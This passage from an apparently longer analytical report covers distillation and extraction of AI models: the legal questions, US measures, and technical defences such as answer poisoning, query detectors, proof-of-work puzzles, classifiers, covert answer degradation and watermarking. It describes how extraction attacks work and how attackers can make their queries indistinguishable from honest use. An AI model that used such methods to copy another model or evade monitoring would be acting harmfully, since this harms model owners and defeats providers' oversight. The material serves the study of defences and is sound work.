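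It is doubtful whether the European rule protects someone who copies a model through an API. The rule covers people entitled to use a copy of a program, but an API customer sends requests to a program on someone else's server. It is also unclear whether a file of learned parameters counts as a computer program. The rule allows people to discover a program's underlying ideas, but that permission may not extend to collecting millions of answers as training data.

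### Contracts, secrets and other people's books

Copyright does little to protect a model's owner against distillation. American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, so text that a model writes by itself has no copyright. Under its terms, OpenAI also assigns to customers any rights it has in the answers they receive.

The companies therefore rely on their terms of service, which forbid customers to use the answers to build competing models. These terms bind only those who agree to them, and if SenseTime bought its transcripts from a vendor, it may never have accepted Anthropic's. American courts have also refused to enforce some contracts against copying. In 2022, an appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions, because federal copyright law took precedence. Using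 stolen payment cards and passwords, however, is illegal whatever the user wants the answers for.

Trade secret law depends on how the copier got the information. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly permits reverse engineering but prohibits theft and misrepresentation, which might include opening accounts under false names. The EU's trade secrets directive likewise allows people to observe and test a product, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. The closest precedent is a US case, *Compulife v Newman* (2020), about a database of life insurance prices. Anyone could get a quote from the owner's website, but a competitor used an automated program to collect about 43 million of them. The appeals court held that this could be an improper way to acquire the database even though each individual quote was public. A model's owner could argue the same about the model's answers, but would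 first have to show that they reveal a secret.

Many critics, including Computer Weekly and Tom's Hardware, reply that the American companies built their own models from other people's work. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. This history makes it harder for the companies to argue that learning from someone else's text is theft in itself. It matters less to the claims about false identities and broken contracts, which do not depend on who owns the answers.

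### Measures in Washington

In April 2026, the Trump administration promised a crackdown on Chinese firms that it said were exploiting American AI models (Associated Press, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*, 2026). That month, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The Straits Times, in *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, describes a draft that would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models, and to consider sanctioning them through the Commerce Department's trade blacklist or the president's emergency economic powers.

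The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without objection, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). The report adds that the White House considers existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets inadequate for large-scale extraction. It also says critics object that a test based on breaking terms of service would let private companies rewrite their contracts to decide which conduct can lead to federal sanctions. They also object that the government could publish a list of offenders based largely on the companies' own accusations. Critics want the bill to target account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. The errors in the September advisory suggest that such a summary would be useful.

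The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. A second proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, was introduced on 22 October and went to a House committee. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, the act would have NIST, the government's standards institute, work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance on detecting and preventing them.

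The measures that have advanced furthest deal with computing power. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule, due to take effect on 19 November, that requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that, by early December, congressional leaders had also agreed that the annual defence package would include three bills on China's ability to buy or make advanced chips.

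## Defences against model extraction and what they stop

A company that sells access to a model has to return useful answers, and a copier can learn from each one. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models under their owners' control, proves that its own scheme and others like it cannot be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited queries and computing power. In practice, a defence succeeds if it makes copying cost more than the copy is worth.

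### Returning less information

The owner can leave detail out of the model's answers. Orekondy and colleagues found that returning only labels makes a trained copy less accurate, while rounding the probabilities makes hardly any difference.

Rounding works better against a copier who solves equations. The two-feature logistic regression from an earlier section had weights of 2 and −1. The table shows what the same three queries recover at different levels of rounding.

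| Decimals returned | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 1.95 | −0.98 |
| 1 | 1.79 | −0.81 |

Hiding a classifier's probabilities from attackers also hides them from honest customers. A clinic that wants a doctor to see every scan with more than a 10% chance of disease needs the probability, because a classifier that returns only "healthy" or "diseased" will label most of those scans healthy. OpenAI and Google similarly limited their API features after Carlini and colleagues' attack on the output layer.

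A language model's reasoning trace is the detail most worth hiding. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw traces since it released o1 in 2024, and shows users a summary instead. Anthropic encrypts Claude's traces. The customer's software receives a block it cannot read and returns it with the next message, so Claude can use its earlier reasoning.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes an additional check, in which the API now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a thinking block no longer match those that produced it. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four other models. On some models, a thinking block also works only for the account that created it or a linked one.

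These checks create work for honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary, or change the available tools partway through. Their developers must adapt the software or let the API drop the affected traces, and Anthropic says dropping them can significantly increase the number of output tokens. Hiding traces also prevents users from checking a model's reasoning for mistakes.

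Hiding a model's reasoning traces still leaves its final answers available for training, and the traces may not have stayed hidden. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), US agencies allege that by mid-2026 Z.AI had used billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning.

### Answers that mislead the copier

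An owner can also add errors to the answers. Suppose a service with two possible labels returns the wrong one at random a fifth of the time. Each answer then carries at most about 0.28 bits of information instead of 1, so a copier needs roughly 3.6 times as many answers. Honest customers also get the wrong label a fifth of the time. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves more generally that, for classifiers with two labels, random errors increase the number of queries an attacker needs by only a logarithmic factor.

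The US agencies recommend adding noise based on differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting how much an output reveals. This has the same trade-off. Help Net Security notes that stronger protection can make the answers less accurate.

Errors chosen to disrupt training can do more damage than random ones. In *Prediction Poisoning* (2020), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz start from the fact that each answer moves the copy's parameters in a particular direction. Let *y* be the target's true probabilities, *ỹ* the altered ones, and *G* a matrix that describes how the copy's log-probabilities depend on its parameters. Their defence chooses *ỹ* to maximise

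$$\left\|\frac{G^{\top}\tilde y}{\|G^{\top}\tilde y\|}-\frac{G^{\top}y}{\|G^{\top}y\|}\right\|^2,$$

while keeping *ỹ* within a set distance of *y*. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the directions, so the defence makes the angle between the true and altered training steps as wide as the distance limit allows.

Suppose the target gives a photograph probabilities of 60% finch, 30% sparrow and 10% wren, and the copy currently gives 40%, 40% and 20%. Training on the target's true probabilities changes the copy's logits in proportion to the differences, which are 20, −10 and −10. If the service returns 41%, 29% and 30% instead, the differences are 1, −11 and 10. Finch is still the top answer for the customer, but the copy's logits move almost at right angles to the direction that the true probabilities would have given.

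In the experiments, this defence multiplied the copies' error rate by up to 85 with little effect on the target's accuracy. The largest increase must come from an easy task, because an error rate can rise 85-fold only if it starts below 1.2%. The owner cannot see the copy, so it has to estimate *G* using a network of its own. If the altered answer must keep the right class in first place, as in the bird example, it still contains a correct label, so it protects the model no better than returning labels alone.

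*QUEEN* (2024) drops this restriction for queries that it classes as sensitive. If *ŷ* is the target's true answer and *ŷ*′ is the defender's estimate of the copy's answer, it is enough to return

$$\tilde y = 2\hat y' - \hat y$$

to reverse the training step. For the bird, this gives 20%, 50% and 30%. The differences from the copy's answer are now −20, 10 and 10, exactly the opposite of the useful step. The customer, however, now reads "sparrow" for a finch. The formula can also produce a negative probability. If the target were 90% sure of "finch" and the copy 40% sure, it would give −10%, which the service would have to correct, so the reversal would no longer be exact.

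*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to reasoning traces. The owner keeps a small stand-in for the copy, with parameters *θ*, and measures its loss *ℓ* on the tasks it wants to protect. At each step the target chooses its next token *v* with a probability proportional to

$$p(v)^{1/\tau}\,e^{\lambda\Delta(v)},\qquad \Delta(v)=\nabla\ell(\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\ln q_\theta(v),$$

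where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the target and the stand-in give the token, and *τ* is the target's usual temperature. Training the stand-in on *v* moves its parameters in the direction of the second gradient, so a positive Δ means that the token would make it worse at the protected tasks. The setting *λ* controls how strongly the target favours such tokens. For example, if two words have probabilities of 60% and 40% and Δ values of −1 and 1, then at *λ* = 0.5 and *τ* = 1 their probabilities become 36% and 64%.

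On a set of school mathematics problems, copies trained on ordinary traces solved roughly half and copies trained on altered traces roughly a quarter, while the target's accuracy hardly changed. The copies belonged to a different model family from the stand-in, so the effect does not depend on guessing the copier's model exactly. But the models were small, with 7 billion parameters in the target and 3 billion in the copies. A higher *λ* would protect the target better but make its answers worse, and the owner must run the stand-in for every token.

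### Looking for unusual queries

An owner who can recognise an attacker can keep giving other customers full-quality answers. PRADA, a detector that Mika Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measures the distance between each new query and the same customer's nearest earlier query that received the same label. For ordinary inputs, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. PRADA uses a standard statistical test to check for that shape and raises an alarm if the fit becomes too poor.

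The attack by Papernot and colleagues produces a different pattern because it makes each new image by changing the pixels of an old one by a fixed amount. With 784 pixels and a step of 0.1, the new image is at most 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the old one, so the distances bunch together. In their tests, Juuti and colleagues detected every extraction attack then known, with no false alarms.

However, those attacks relied heavily on artificial inputs. Orekondy and colleagues' attack sends ordinary photographs, which look much more like normal use. A detector may also raise many false alarms when millions of customers use a service in different ways, even if it raised none on a few test datasets.

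### A limit on watching queries

In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Ari Karchmer asked how much any detector of this kind could guarantee. He considered defences that examine a customer's queries and decide whether to keep answering. Such a defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it stops attackers from obtaining a good copy.

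To avoid detection by a defence with both properties, an attacker would have to query like an honest customer, and so would learn little more than from random examples. Such a defence would be valuable because, as Angluin and Kharitonov showed, some targets are easy to copy with chosen queries but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, hard to copy from random examples.

Karchmer proved that no efficient defence can have both properties for every target that a decision tree of moderate size can represent, assuming that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. In this problem, a learner tries to find a secret selection of bit positions from example inputs, each labelled by whether the selected bits contain an odd number of ones. The learner can do this by solving linear equations if every label is correct, but nobody knows a fast method if a fixed fraction of the labels are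 wrong at random. The proof relies on a strong form of the assumption, that even some algorithms that take far longer than polynomial time cannot solve the problem.

If the assumption holds, an attacker can hide a pattern that helps them learn the target in queries that no efficient observer can distinguish from honest ones. A detector that could tell them apart would provide a fast way to attack the parity problem. The proof for pseudorandom functions has the same form.

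The theorem covers decision trees and assumes that honest customers send queries from a distribution an attacker can imitate mathematically, which is easier for strings of bits than for photographs of birds. It therefore doesn't show that anyone can copy a large neural network this way, and it doesn't cover defences that check identities, charge money or change the answers. Detectors can still catch careless attackers, but an owner cannot rely on one to catch an attacker whose queries look like ordinary use.

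### Linking accounts

Providers therefore also examine who sends queries and when. A single request may look normal, but KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explains that repeated requests, similar wording, payment methods and timing can together reveal a campaign. Filters that judge requests one at a time did poorly against SkillClone.

The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for individual subscriptions that generate as much traffic as a large company. Help Net Security adds round-the-clock use, coordinated behaviour across accounts and sudden changes in identifying details. Some honest customers also show these signs, such as a small firm that runs coding agents overnight.

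Monitoring can detect a campaign while it is under way. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched to it within 24 hours. Anthropic found Moonshot's campaign harder to recognise as a single operation because Moonshot used several types of account.

A provider sees only the traffic on its own service, so the agencies urge model developers, cloud companies and resellers to share internet addresses, query volumes and timing patterns. They also recommend stronger identity checks, which mean more paperwork and less privacy for honest customers.

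### Raising the price

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), Adam Dziedzic and colleagues leave the answers unchanged but require the customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. The computer must find a number that, when combined with a given text and put through a scrambling function, produces a result starting with a certain number of zero bits. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, but the service can check a solution in one step.

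The service uses tools from differential privacy to estimate how much a customer's queries reveal about the model, and makes the puzzles harder as that amount grows. In the experiments, attackers needed up to 100 times as much computation, and regular users at most twice as much. But the service also gives harder puzzles to honest customers with unusual inputs, and gives ordinary ones to attackers whose inputs resemble ordinary use. The extra computation also deters a student more than it deters a large company.

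The owner can instead cap the number of answers. Let *d* measure the complexity of the model, let *ε* be the error below which a copy is too good, and let *δ* be the learner's permitted chance of failing to reach it. *OML* proves that an owner who wants to prevent such copies must keep the number *N* of answers to random queries below

$$N < c\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for some constant *c*. An owner who wants to stop even rough copies needs a lower cap, and doubling *ε* divides it by four. The bound shows how a cap has to change with the owner's aim, but an owner would need to know *c* and *d* to turn it into a number of queries.

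Usage caps on individual accounts do little against a campaign that uses thousands of accounts. The accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. A cap low enough to restrict those accounts would also restrict many ordinary customers.

### Anthropic's figures for October 2026

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported that a combination of these defences had reduced the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers obtained by 90% to 99%, measured in reasoning tokens, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

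Anthropic restricted the movement of traces between conversations and accounts, and added a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* says the classifier works in two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an earlier two-stage system, built to stop people from getting round Claude's safety rules. Its first stage uses little compute and screens all traffic by monitoring Claude's internal activity, while a more powerful second stage examines only suspicious exchanges. This design keeps the added compute to about 1%. The distillation classifier may differ in its details.

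Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours of a campaign starting, and imposed usage caps. Since 24 September, it has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude generates no answer, to make repeated attempts expensive. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, this can also affect legitimate customers.

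Anthropic says the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, but honest requests could still make up a large share of those it blocks. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt, and the classifier catches 90% of attempts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 attempts and 999 honest requests. If attempts were ten times as common, about a tenth of the blocked requests would be honest.

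The defences also cost Anthropic revenue. The company says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At its 2025 prices for Sonnet models, each trillion tokens would have brought in $3 million to $15 million, depending on the mix of input and output.

Anthropic reported all these results itself, and no independent auditor has confirmed them. The company can count only the extraction it detects, so a campaign it missed would make the figures look better. Distillers may also have moved to other providers. The reported delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 only weakly supports Anthropic's claim.

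Clubic reports that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold against new techniques. According to KultureGeek, the company has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat them.

### Secretly giving suspects worse answers

The September advisory also recommends that providers secretly change the answers they give to distillers. According to Help Net Security, it suggests giving suspected distillers shallower reasoning, an inconsistent style or answers from a less capable model. Once a provider has confirmed that the activity is malicious, it can alter the responses more generally.

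Accounts of the advice differ on how much evidence a provider needs before secretly altering its answers. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes doing so for requests that are malicious with "high confidence". The threshold in the advisory's own summary is only that the provider suspects a distillation attempt.

If a provider secretly gives a distiller slightly worse answers instead of an error message, the distiller may not realise that the provider has noticed and may train on those answers. But the NSA, CISA and FBI also say that the Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. If so, the companies the advice is aimed at may be more likely to notice bad answers than an ordinary customer who has been wrongly flagged.

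The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* similarly objects that every ordinary customer flagged by mistake gets worse answers and cannot find out. If that customer uses the model to write code or summarise medical records, the errors could harm other people too. The agencies do recommend telling AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes to a model. Otherwise, a safety test might measure the degraded version.

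Anthropic had already tried secret degradation for a different purpose. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the model less effective at helping to develop advanced language models, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. But it sent requests that looked like distillation to a weaker model and told the user.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) argues that secrecy also makes a filter harder to improve, because users cannot report mistakes they cannot see. After widespread criticism, Anthropic made the restriction visible within days. A commenter on the essay said the visible version produced many more false positives, which suggests that openness also has a drawback. But users of the visible version knew they were getting a weaker model and could complain or go elsewhere.

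### Proving a theft afterwards

If a copier succeeds anyway, the owner may want to prove where the copy came from. One method is to train the target to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, then check whether a suspected copy does the same. But if the copier never sent those inputs, the copy will probably not give those answers, just as a copy of the road-sign classifier would probably not react to the sticker.

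Hengrui Jia and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with entangled watermarks. They trained the target to process the secret inputs with the same internal features as ordinary ones, so that a copy would learn both together. An owner could identify a copy with 95% confidence using fewer than 100 queries, and the target lost less than 0.81 percentage points of accuracy on average. A test at that level can still flag up to one in 20 models that aren't copies, so an owner checking many competitors would need a stricter threshold.

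A language model's owner can mark all the text the model generates. One common method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists at each step, then slightly raises the probability of choosing a token from the first. In text from an unmarked model, about half the tokens come from the first list. If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens from a suspect model come from that list, the excess is four standard deviations, which would happen by chance about three times in 100,000.

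Tom Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on marked text retain traces of the mark. With access to a suspect model's weights, they could detect the training with a false-positive probability below 1 in 100,000, even if only 5% of the training text was marked. But detection shows only that the model learned from the text. The developer might have found the text on public web pages, as DeepSeek says it did with some of OpenAI's answers, without querying the target.

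Cruder evidence has the same problem. Zhao and colleagues note that some suspected copies closely resemble the original in their response patterns and even in how they identify themselves, but a model could also learn both from conversations that other people posted online.

Fingerprints require no change to the target, so they don't make it worse for honest users. The owner looks for inputs on which the target and its copies make the same unusual mistake but independently trained models do not. Nils Lukas and colleagues reported in 2021 that their fingerprints perfectly separated the copies from the independent models in their tests. A larger or more varied set of independent models might include some that make the same mistakes.

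Dataset inference, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed in the same year, tests a suspect model for traces of the target's training data. A classifier's training examples tend to lie further from its decision boundaries than new examples do, and copies retain some of this difference. By revealing only 50 training examples, an owner could claim with more than 99% confidence that a model was a copy.

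That should mean fewer than one false accusation in 100, but the calculation assumes that a model that wasn't stolen responds to the owner's training data as it does to any other data. Sebastian Szyller and colleagues later showed that the method can wrongly flag a model as stolen when its developer trained it independently, on different data from the same source. This might happen with two hospitals that have similar scanners and patients. The true rate of false accusations could then be much higher than 1%.

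In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2024), Jian Liu and colleagues showed that a dishonest accuser could choose test inputs that made an independent model look stolen. The problem affected several leading methods, and they demonstrated it on a commercial Amazon service. A court would therefore need to know how the accuser chose the inputs. Ideally, a neutral expert would choose them instead.

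Even a reliable test may be of limited use in court. A commentary by LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, concludes that distillation as the American companies describe it is very unlikely to support a successful trade secret claim under current law. It considers false identities and misrepresented credentials a more serious legal question. On that view, records of how a copier opened and used its accounts may help an owner more than a watermark.
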